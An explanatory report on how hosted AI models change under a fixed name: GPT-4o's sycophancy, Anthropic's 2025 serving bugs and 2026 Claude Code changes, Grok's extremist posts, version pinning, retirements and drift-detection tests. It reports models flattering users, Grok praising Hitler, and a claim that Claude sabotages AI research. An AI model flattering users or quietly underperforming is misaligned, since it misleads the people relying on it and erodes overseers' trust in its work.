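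Other companies' models have the same tendency. Researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford built a test called ELEPHANT, which measures how much a model affirms users' flattering image of themselves. They found sycophancy in every model they tested, according to VentureBeat's *After GPT-4o backlash, researchers benchmark models on moral endorsement*. In 2026 Anthropic reported sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, in a passage that Willison quotes. The share was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality.

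These figures can't be compared because each team defines sycophancy differently. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) reviews the common methods and finds weaknesses in all of them. In one popular test, researchers ask the model "Are you sure?" after a correct answer and check whether it backs down. A model that does so may be sycophantic, or it may just be unreliable.

### Is it fixed?

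Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, agreed that OpenAI should have tested for sycophancy but doubted that the missing test was the whole problem. He asked what the results would have been if OpenAI had run one (sjadler, 2025, *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*). Experts told Goldman (2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*) that there was no easy fix.

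One reason is that people like warmth, which seems to conflict with accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in *Nature* in April 2026 that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic (cited in *Pander Score*, 2026). When OpenAI released GPT-5, some users complained that the new model was cold and that they had lost a friend. By October 2025 Altman was promising to let ChatGPT be friendlier again, and the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI had launched HH partly because people came back to it more often, and the company still had a strong reason to want that. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the question now is about its successors.

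OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, let bad behaviour block a launch even when the numbers looked good, sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early, and announce even subtle updates. Some of this seems to have happened. In June 2025 it withdrew a new version of another model, o4-mini, after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. Such monitoring is a better way to find faults than waiting for users to complain, though a flattering answer might not raise a flag. OpenAI's release notes have also become more specific about tone. In March 2026, for example, it announced that an update would reduce teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe".

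Announcements help only if they reach the people who depend on the model. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for gpt-5-chat-latest, the API alias that follows GPT-5 in ChatGPT, with results from an August test. In August the model showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed. GPT-4o's results barely changed between the two tests, which suggests that the model behind the alias had changed rather than the testing method.

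OpenAI may have announced this change. On 3 October it published a note about an update to help GPT-5 recognise users in distress, and the tests took place early that month. But the note mentioned only ChatGPT. A developer who used the alias and had no reason to follow ChatGPT news could have missed a near-total reversal in how the model treated vulnerable users, though this time the change was for the better.

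## Serving bugs, default settings and prompts that alter a model under the same name

OpenAI made ChatGPT more flattering by training a new version of the model. But a model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same, because the weights are only one part of what produces an answer. In a 2024 statement that Willison reproduced, Jason Clinton of Anthropic responded to users' complaints that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. He said that every server loaded the same frozen file and that the company did not see "anywhere where drift could happen". Clinton may have been right about Claude 3, but over the next two years Anthropic found faults in several parts of the system other than the weights.

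### Between the weights and the answer

When a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a bug, the program assembles the text the model will read. It puts a system prompt before the request and adds the conversation so far, including the model's reasoning from earlier steps. It also sends an effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. More reasoning usually gives better results but takes longer and uses more computing power.

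Anthropic's router then picks a server. In 2025 the company ran Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It has since added AMD's chips, according to a company video that Willison transcribed. Each kind of chip needs its own software to do the same calculation.

The server calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To avoid nonsense, it discards all but the most likely tokens, whose probabilities together reach a threshold such as 99%. It then picks one of these at random, favouring the likelier ones, adds it to the text and starts again.

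| Layer | What it determines | Fault or change there |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The model's standing instructions | A length limit in Claude Code, 2026; old instructions in Grok, 2025 |
| Conversation history | What the model can read of its earlier work | Claude Code deleted earlier reasoning, 2026 |
| Reasoning effort | How long the model reasons | Claude Code's default fell from high to medium, 2026 |
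| Routing | Which server answers | Requests went to the wrong servers, 2025 |
| Hardware-specific code | The probabilities of the next tokens | Stray foreign characters and broken code, 2025 |
| Token selection | The token that appears in the answer | The likeliest token sometimes vanished, 2025 |

A name such as Sonnet 4 refers to the weights, so a provider can change any of these layers and keep the name.

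### Three faults in August and September 2025

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic began accidentally sending some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming feature that would allow inputs of up to a million tokens. These requests got worse answers, though Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) does not explain why. At first the error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing misrouted many more, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

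The harm was uneven because Anthropic's routing is "sticky", which means that after one message goes to a server of the wrong type, the next messages in the conversation probably go there too. Suppose there were 100 conversations of 20 messages each during the worst hour. If each message had an independent 16% chance of being misrouted, about 97 of the conversations would include at least one bad answer, and typically three. With perfectly sticky routing, 16 conversations would be misrouted throughout and the other 84 would be unaffected. The reality was somewhere in between, so some users could have repeated problems while others noticed none.

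The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured the TPU servers behind its own API. A speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Willison (2025) mentions an earlier notice of a 56.5-hour fault in the two Opus models, which was probably this one.

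The third fault was in token selection. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that Claude on TPUs sometimes dropped the most probable token even when set to always choose it. They added a workaround and later traced the problem to rounding. The model computes probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the TPU's processors work natively with 32-bit ones. The compiler, which translates code into the chip's instructions, therefore moves some steps to 32 bits to save time. Different steps could then give different tokens the highest probability.

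For example, suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.4012. Near that value, the 16-bit format can only store numbers about 0.002 apart, so it rounds the probability to 0.4004. If one step records the highest probability as 0.4012 and the next step searches the rounded numbers for a token with at least that probability, it finds none, and the most likely token drops out.

On 26 August 2025 Anthropic deployed new code that fixed the rounding mismatch, and removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug. To find the most probable tokens quickly across dozens of chips, Anthropic used an approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely ones. For certain models and numbers of simultaneous requests, it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token, such as "4"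 after "2 + 2 =", leaving the model with only wrong answers to choose from.

Whether the bug appeared depended on which calculations ran just before or after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported matching symptoms. It also did so for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers could not reproduce the bug in that model. It then replaced the approximate method with an exact one that took little extra time to run.

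As with Google Cloud's blank fields and CrowdStrike's missing 21st item, an ordinary change exposed a flaw that was already there.

### Why detection took weeks

Anthropic deployed its fix for the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after it began. Its engineers check a change with standard tests and spot checks, then release it to a small group before releasing it more widely, but these steps caught none of the three faults.

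One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If it writes a wrong word or a broken line of code, it may correct the error a few lines later, and a test that checks only the final result will then pass.

Small faults are also hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of test questions right, and misrouting a request halves that. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average score falls by about 0.3 percentage points. Chance alone can move the score on a 1,000-question test by more than a point, so nobody would notice the drop. If 16% are misrouted, the score falls by more than six points, which is easy to see if test requests are routed the same way as customers' requests. Anthropic's may not have been, since one of its remedies was to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

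Users' complaints were a better signal, but a confusing one. In early August there were too few to stand out from the usual complaints about any popular product. By the end of the month, three faults were producing different symptoms in different models at different rates. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, because it had no clear way of matching online reports to its own recent changes. Its privacy rules, which most customers would want, also slowed the search. They limit when engineers may read a user's conversation, especially if the user has not sent it in as feedback, so engineers often couldn't look at the answers people were complaining about.

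InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who criticized Anthropic's published code for reproducing the compiler bug because it only prints results, whereas a unit test would check them automatically every time the code changed. Hearn thought the company was relying too heavily on broad evaluations. A small automatic test of whether the most probable token survives selection would be far more sensitive to this fault than a broad evaluation. But the test might still have missed the bug, which appeared only in some configurations and sometimes disappeared when engineers looked for it.

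Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind asked whether running on three kinds of hardware was worth the trouble. Doing so certainly creates more places for bugs, but it also limited how far these bugs spread. The two TPU faults did not affect customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's clouds, and the routing fault reached at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

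### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The next wave of complaints, in March and April 2026, was caused by changes to the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in Claude Code. These also affected Cowork, a related agent for general office work, and the Agent SDK, a toolkit developers use to build their own agents.

Anthropic made the first change on purpose. Some users had complained that Opus 4.6 reasoned for so long that Claude Code seemed to have frozen. On 4 March the company lowered the default effort from high to medium, which in its tests was much faster and only slightly less capable on most tasks. A message in the product explained the change, and anyone could switch back. People soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most users stayed on medium,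 and on 7 April it restored the higher default.

That change was announced, but many people seem not to have connected a message about a setting with the worse code they got afterwards.

The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code sends the whole conversation to the model at every turn. To avoid processing all of it each time, Anthropic stores a processed copy, called a cache, but discards it after a period of inactivity. The next message then requires processing the whole conversation again. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team said that in an extreme case, a conversation of 900,000 tokens, one message after an hour's break could use up a significant part of a user's allowance. The engineers therefore decided that when a user returned after more than an hour, Claude Code would shorten the text by dropping the model's older reasoning once.

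Instead, it dropped the older reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The model still had a record of its actions but less and less of the reasoning behind them, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. Because the text kept changing, the stored copies also stopped being useful, which probably explains why some people reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and Anthropic's own employees, who use Claude Code at work. It appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour, and an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid it in most of the sessions where engineers looked for it. The engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April. Afterwards they had two of their models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also read the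 related code, and Opus 4.6 did not.

The third change came on 16 April, with the release of Opus 4.7. That model tends to write a lot, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited it to 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. But Anthropic says that writing at length makes Opus 4.7 better at hard problems, so a limit risked making it worse at them. When engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They removed the line on 20 April.

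A 3% drop on one test is small, and probably few users could have detected it by themselves. The other two changes probably caused most of the complaints, which had started weeks before the length limit existed.

None of the three changes affected the API. Companies whose software calls the API directly write their own system prompts, keep their own history and choose their own effort settings, so they would have had the same Opus 4.6 throughout, but companies that had built their agents with Anthropic's toolkit were exposed to the changes. The 2025 faults, by contrast, were on Anthropic's servers and did affect its API.

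Outside measurements of the damage vary in quality. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files, with 234,760 actions, and found that the agent had shifted from studying the code first to editing it straight away. That fits both reduced effort and missing reasoning. Dave Kennedy, head of the security company TrustedSec, reported a 47% drop in code quality, which is hard to judge without knowing how the team combined defects, security problems and completed tasks into one score. Tests by the security company Veracode, also cited in Nolan's *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (2026), are poor evidence of a decline that spring, because Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks and the much older Opus 4.1 did so in 51%.

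Users on Reddit raised another possibility that Anthropic's report doesn't cover. Claude Code passes some tasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, and they said it did so more often than people expected, which only the detailed logs showed. One commenter pointed out that a person at the keyboard can see and correct poor work, but in an automated pipeline the damage may surface three tasks later.

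### An upstream change to the Grok bot

xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, runs a Grok account on the social network X that replies to people in public. On 8 July 2025 it posted praise of Adolf Hitler and antisemitic conspiracy theories. xAI's explanation, in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, is that at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July it had updated code upstream of the bot, and the update accidentally brought obsolete instructions back into use. Because of them, the bot drew on existing posts by X users even when those posts were extremist, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

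The update was live for 16 hours. xAI froze Grok's account that evening, though people could still talk to the bot privately. The company then deleted the old instructions, reorganised the code around them and published the bot's new system prompt.

This account is plausible but probably incomplete. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the preceding weekend xAI had changed Grok's public instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Musk at first blamed the bot for being too compliant with users. A few days later, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, he wrote that he had spent several hours on the problem with the system prompt and found "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". If the underlying model was part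 of the problem, deleting the old instructions removed the trigger but left some of the cause in place.

### How many users each fault touched

| Fault or change | Time until the fix | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests, 2025 | 30 days, longer on some clouds | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour; about 30% of Claude Code users at least once |
| Corrupted output, 2025 | 3 to 8 days | Some requests to three models on Anthropic's own API |
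| Lost tokens, 2025 | 9 days for Haiku 3.5, 17 for Opus 3 | Some requests to Haiku 3.5, and probably some to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
| Lower default effort, 2026 | 34 days | Most Claude Code users, since most kept the default |
| Deleted reasoning, 2026 | 15 days | Claude Code sessions resumed after an hour's break |
| Length limit, 2026 | 4 days | Potentially all Claude Code sessions on three models |
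| Grok's old instructions, 2025 | 16 hours | Anyone who addressed the bot on X, and everyone who read its replies |

The companies published few actual counts of affected users, so the comparison is rough, but the number of people affected had little to do with how fast the fix came. The lower effort setting reached most Claude Code users and lasted more than a month. The Grok fault ended within a day because anyone could see that the posts were appalling, whereas slightly worse code is easy to mistake for normal variation in output.

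Overlapping faults make diagnosis harder. On 1 April 2026, for example, two colleagues could both have been using Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with only one of them affected. Someone who kept the default effort and resumed a session after a long lunch would have had both of the faults then active, while someone who set the effort to high and worked without a break would have had neither. If they compared notes, they would probably have blamed the first person's prompts. Anthropic's engineers had much the same trouble with thousands of such reports, which together looked like a vague decline with no clear start date.

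For a business that depends on the model, a partial fault is less dangerous at any given moment than a crash. If a company's 1,000 agents had each sent one request to Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, about 160 would have gone to the wrong servers, and the company could have carried on with the rest. But no error message would have shown which 160 answers to check, and the fault could have gone on for weeks.

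### Suspicions of deliberate degradation

Many users believed that Anthropic was deliberately making Claude worse to save computing power. The company denied this in 2025: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The denial is convincing for the 2025 faults. Putting Thai characters in an English answer saves no money, and neither, as far as anyone can tell, does sending a short request to a server built for long ones. The suspicion does have some basis, because two of the three faults arose in code meant to make the servers faster. A company under pressure to serve more people with the same chips will write more code of this kind, some of which will have bugs.

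The spring of 2026 is less clear-cut. According to Nolan, Anthropic implied for weeks that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users said they felt gaslit. The complaints turned out to be "grounded in real problems" (Willison, 2026). Anthropic also told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. Lower effort and shorter histories both save computing power, and one commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that reducing delays was a convenient excuse for cutting costs.

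The company may have had both motives, since a change that makes a product faster usually makes it cheaper to run. In March, Anthropic knowingly accepted slightly worse answers in return for speed. Its statement that "we never intentionally degrade our models" is true only if "models" means the weights and not the settings that most customers use. Deleting the reasoning was plainly a mistake, because it used up customers' allowances faster and made Anthropic process more text.

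Two months later, in June 2026, Anthropic withdrew a policy that had covertly restricted researchers using its new model, Claude Fable 5, to build competing models (Dent, 2026, *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*). The policy had a narrow target and wasn't meant to save computing power, so it doesn't show that the earlier denials were false, but it made them harder to trust.

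The accusation surfaced again in November, when Pietro Schirano, a developer who had once worked for Anthropic on contract, wrote that Claude models sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage" and built a tool that sends such work to rival models. Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus replied that the company does not degrade answers about AI research "at serving time" but had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills in training (Pearl, 2026, *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*). Schirano's claim is one user's impression, and a model that lacks a skill may fail in ways that look like sabotage. Arbus's reply distinguishes changes to the weights from changes to the layers around them, but a researcher who gets a bad answer can't tell which is responsible.

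## Pinned versions, retirement dates and tests for silent change

Developers who call a model through an API can pin a version by requesting a dated snapshot instead of an alias. This rules out one of these causes, a change to the weights. Pinning protected most of OpenAI's API customers from the sycophancy update of April 2025. But everything around the weights can still change, and the provider decides when to retire the snapshot.

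### What a fixed name fixes

OpenAI offers both fixed and changing model names. A program that requests gpt-5-2025-08-07 gets the version from August 2025, while one that requests chat-latest gets the newest model in ChatGPT's paid plans. OpenAI updated chat-latest on 24 November 2026 and expects to keep updating it regularly. It recommends other models for products that customers rely on.

Google makes a weaker promise. It advises most developers to use a specific "stable" model name, but says only that stable models "usually don't change". Its aliases, which end in "latest", move to each new release, even a preview or experimental one, after two weeks' notice by email. In January 2026 Google pointed two of them, gemini-pro-latest and gemini-flash-latest, to previews of Gemini 3.

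Anthropic's model names can look like aliases without being aliases. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, claude-opus-4-5 is the same model as claude-opus-4-5-20251101, and both names retire together. Newer names, such as claude-opus-5-5, have no date. Anthropic also defines a "legacy" model as one that will no longer receive updates, which implies that current models might. It doesn't specify whether an update could change the weights.

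Even when a customer pins a strict snapshot, the provider can still rewrite its serving code, move the model to other chips or tighten the safety filters that screen requests and answers. Anthropic's serving faults in 2025 affected customers who had pinned Sonnet 4. A stricter filter could also block some of the overdose cases that a hospital's software summarises, even though the model is the one the hospital tested.

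The rules for requests can change too. Many developers used to set a model's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is. Anthropic removed this setting in the API version of 21 October 2026, which rejects any request that includes it.

### How much notice customers get

Anthropic retires old models to free capacity for new ones. The three companies differ in how long they wait before retiring a model and in how they handle requests that arrive afterwards.

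| Provider | Minimum notice | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised ones, sometimes only 2 weeks for previews | Fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Fail with a 404 ("not found") error |
| Google, Gemini API | 2 weeks for previews | Fail, or go to another model |

In practice, notice can be shorter than the table suggests. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions in the API on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice for models that look generally available. OpenAI's policy allows a faster timetable for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no such reason here.

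Anthropic gave about six months' notice when it retired Claude 2 and Opus 3, but it has given only 60 to 62 days in its six announcements since December 2025. It also publishes an earliest retirement date for each current model, typically a year after release, so a customer who starts using Fable 5.2 today can count on it until November 2027.

Google has moved fastest. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash as a stable model on 13 August 2026, and eight weeks later it announced in its release notes that it was redirecting requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. On the same day it redirected Gemini 3.5 Flash, which its documentation had used as the example of a stable name. On 18 September Google wrote that its Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would stay available until further notice. It gave notice of a change on 2 November, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*,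 and from 1 December it redirected Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) argues that redirecting requests to another model is worse for developers than a shutdown. A shutdown produces errors on the first day, whereas a redirected request may succeed and return a different model's answer at a different price. The redirect can also break only some requests. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* warns that the model ignores a custom temperature but returns an error for a custom frequency penalty, a setting that discourages repeated words. A program that had set a low temperature to get consistent answers would lose that consistency without an error message.

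Firerun is right about a program whose owner tested it carefully on one model. For a recipe chatbot that nobody maintains, a slightly different answer is better than none. Google uses both approaches. Unlike the Gemini API, its cloud platform typically returns a 404 error for a retired model name, according to Google's *Model versions*.

### One deadline for everyone

A retirement date gives thousands of companies the same deadline for moving to a newer model, which they would otherwise do at different times. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 (including its mini, nano and pro versions), o3 and o3-pro on 11 December 2026. Any program that still uses one of these models will then fail at its next request.

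The retirement of a pinned version is a common-cause failure that every owner can prepare for, so it should do much less damage than an outage of the same size. The programs that fail will be those whose owners missed the email, had left the company or ran out of time. But a program that breaks this way stays broken until somebody changes it, and owners who rely on the same consultants or support desk will need help in the same week.

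OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all five GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots that shut down in January. Customers who take this advice will also come to depend on a single set of weights, instead of five whose faults may differ.

Some customers also have to replace fine-tuned models, which they have trained further on their own examples, because these shut down with the model they were built on. A company with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will lose it on 14 January, but can't start training a successor through OpenAI's self-service platform after 6 January. Companies that had never used the platform lost that option in May.

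Many businesses reach a model through another company's product and get their deadline from that company. Make, which lets customers build automated workflows, warned in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows using Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. The data company Snowflake set an earlier date for Opus 4 in *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*. It chose 1 May, about six weeks before Anthropic's own shutdown and 17 days after Anthropic had announced that shutdown. Anthropic emails customers who use the model through its API, and tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves.

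Providers sometimes postpone shutdowns, which may lead people to wait. OpenAI said in an email, reproduced in the forum post *Deprecation notice*, that it would shut down a text-to-speech snapshot on 23 July 2026. It now gives the date as 6 January 2027.

### The removals of GPT-4o

ChatGPT users cannot pin a snapshot. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu the same day, without warning. Many users protested, some because they had built their work around the old model and others because they were attached to its manner. Within about a day Altman said paying users could have it back, and he later promised plenty of notice before any future removal. GPT-4o remained available through the API, so software built on its snapshots was unaffected.

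OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. By then, according to the company, only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day. That figure understates the demand, because people on the free plan could not choose it.

The alias chatgpt-4o-latest closed in the same month. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model* reported that OpenAI was encouraging developers to adopt GPT-5.1 for most new work. Developers who did so have to move again by 1 April 2027, when GPT-5.1 shuts down. The dated GPT-4o snapshots will have stayed available for 17 months after OpenAI first removed the model from ChatGPT.

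VentureBeat also reported the view that the campaign to save GPT-4o was evidence against the model, because it had become so good at catering to people's preferences that they resisted its retirement. That view may be unfair to the users, but keeping an old snapshot available does preserve the model's faults along with its strengths.

### How a better model breaks a working system

A replacement model usually scores higher on average than the old one, but it may fail on cases that the old one handled correctly. Researchers call such a case a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of all cases that are negative flips.

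Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort 1,000 claims, and an update raises its accuracy from 80% to 85% while 5% of the claims newly fail:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The update fixes 100 claims and breaks 50. These counts can't be calculated from the two accuracy figures alone, which are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 150 broken claims. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, about 120 claims would break.

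Whether the insurer is better off depends on how its staff check for errors. If they have learned that the old version misreads handwritten forms, they may check all of those by hand, so the 200 old errors do little harm. The 50 new errors may be in typed forms, which nobody checks. More wrong decisions would then reach customers even though the model has improved.

In *MUSCLE*, an early study of the problem in language models, Apple researchers Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) compared pairs of older and newer open models, such as Llama 1 and Llama 2. They trained a small add-on for each model to do a particular task, such as grade-school maths or summarising a conversation. Although they trained the old and new add-ons in the same way, they still found negative flips across a variety of tasks and models.

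They then trained a second add-on for the new model to reduce the flips. During training, they pushed this add-on towards the new model's predictions wherever it predicted the right next token, and towards the old model's wherever it was wrong. This cut negative flips by up to 40%, with the largest reduction in the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. The method requires access to the weights of both versions, so the provider of a hosted model could use it, but a customer can't.

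Echterhoff and colleagues also count cases in which both versions are wrong in different ways. A user may have worked around a familiar mistake, and a new mistake makes the workaround useless.

More recent evidence on hosted models comes largely from complaints. In *Please don't discontinue Gemini 2.5 Flash* (2026), one developer reported that Gemini 3 Flash did worse on the company's own tests, even after the team had adjusted its prompts to follow Google's guidance. Another had found that the closest alternative in speed and performance fell far short of the old model. A developer in the thread *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* wrote that Gemini 3 Flash hallucinated 90% of the time on a simple task that an older preview had done reliably. These complaints don't show how common the problem is, because people whose upgrade went well have no reason to post them.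 But they are what we would expect to hear after negative flips from the few customers whose whole business consists of the cases that flipped.

### Watching for silent change

Owners of dependent systems can test a replacement model before the old one's retirement date. A silent change comes without warning, so they have to keep testing a model that is supposed to stay the same. The simplest way is to send it a fixed set of prompts with known answers every day and compare the scores.

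Chen, Zaharia and Zou made this idea famous in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023). They gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many people took the results as proof that GPT-4 had become much less capable.

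The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had mistaken a change in behaviour for a change in capability. All 500 numbers in the test were prime, and the March version nearly always answered "prime" while the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was working out the answer. The June version's programs failed mostly because it put formatting marks around its code, and the researchers hadn't checked whether the code inside was correct. Chen and colleagues later added 500 numbers that were not prime. On the larger set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, about what a model would score by giving the same answer every time.

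The objection refutes the claim that GPT-4 had lost an ability to recognise primes, but it matters much less for dependent systems. If a company's software ran the model's code directly, the share of programs that ran would have fallen from 52% to 10%. Even good code would have failed because of the formatting marks around it until someone changed the software.

A second method doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin, in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), collected many answers to each prompt from two sources and tested whether they could have come from the same distribution. If the models are the same, answers from different sources should resemble each other about as much as answers from the same source do. They compared 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had published, and 11 gave a different distribution of answers. The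 answers were not necessarily worse, but customers of those 11 services who had tested Meta's published model were not getting quite the same one.

The cheapest method compares probabilities instead of answers. Some APIs can return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, usually as logarithms. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a model the single letter "x" and recorded these probabilities for the first token of its reply. The probabilities vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, because a server processes several customers' requests together and successive requests may go to different chips, so they compared averages over ten requests from each of two dates. To check whether a difference was more than noise, they repeatedly shuffled the 20 results into two random groups and counted how often those groups differed by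 at least as much.

They tested the method on 290 slightly altered copies of five small open models. They measured accuracy as the chance that a test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
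| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The lead over the algebra questions is small enough to be chance, but the difference in cost is very large. Token probabilities were also far better at detecting some kinds of small change. They reliably revealed the removal of about a thousandth of a model's weights, whereas Model Equality Testing detected the removal only when half the weights were gone.

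Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found nine likely changes among 14 services at Fireworks (2.2 per service per year) and 11 among 71 at Chutes (0.8 per service per year). The test can't show what changed, and some of these events may have been harmless replacements of chips or software. But a customer who pins a model on such a service should probably expect something in the underlying system to change about once a year.

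Only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities. A one-letter prompt also can't reveal a filter that blocks only medical questions, and it is likely to miss a fault that affects few requests. When Anthropic was misrouting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, ten test requests would have had a 92% chance of all going to the right servers.

Research in 2026 has focused on cheap tests that ordinary customers can run. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) assumes a user with no special access and weighs cost against both missed changes and false alarms. A test that wrongly reports a change 5% of the time, run every hour, would raise about 440 false alarms a year. Reducing that to one a year would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a low-cost test for relays,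 which are services that pass requests on to a model and could substitute a different one.

Developers used to set the temperature to zero so that a model would give nearly the same answer each time. Some providers no longer allow this, which makes fixed tests noisier. Developers then have to repeat each prompt more often to tell a change in the model from random variation.

### How many calls a test needs

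Tests that take little effort can show that something changed, but finding out whether a system now makes more mistakes requires grading its answers, and a lot of them if the mistakes are rare.

Suppose a model gets 2% of a company's requests wrong, and the company wants to know if this rises to 3%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The standard formula for the number of calls in each period is

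n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.02)²

The first bracket comes from the two chosen risks, the second measures how much the error counts vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference to be detected. The result is about 3,800 calls before the change and 3,800 after it. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes only about 1,100 calls in each period, because doubling the difference divides the number by more than three.

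If the company can grade 100 answers a day, it needs 38 days after the change to collect enough graded answers. By then the worse model has made about 38 extra mistakes in those answers, and more in any ungraded ones.

Running the same prompts before and after a change is more efficient, because hard and easy questions then affect both scores equally. If 1.2% of the prompts newly fail and 0.2% newly succeed, the failure rate rises by the same one percentage point, and about 1,100 prompts, each run twice, are enough to detect it. The saving is smaller if the model's answers to the same prompt vary a lot, and the company has to choose prompts that resemble what its customers ask.

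### Pin, or keep up?

Pinning a model version lets a company choose when to switch and test the new version first. It also helps other customers, because when companies switch at different times, a bad release doesn't affect them all on the same day, and the first to switch can warn the rest. That benefit shrinks if nearly everyone waits until the old version's retirement date.

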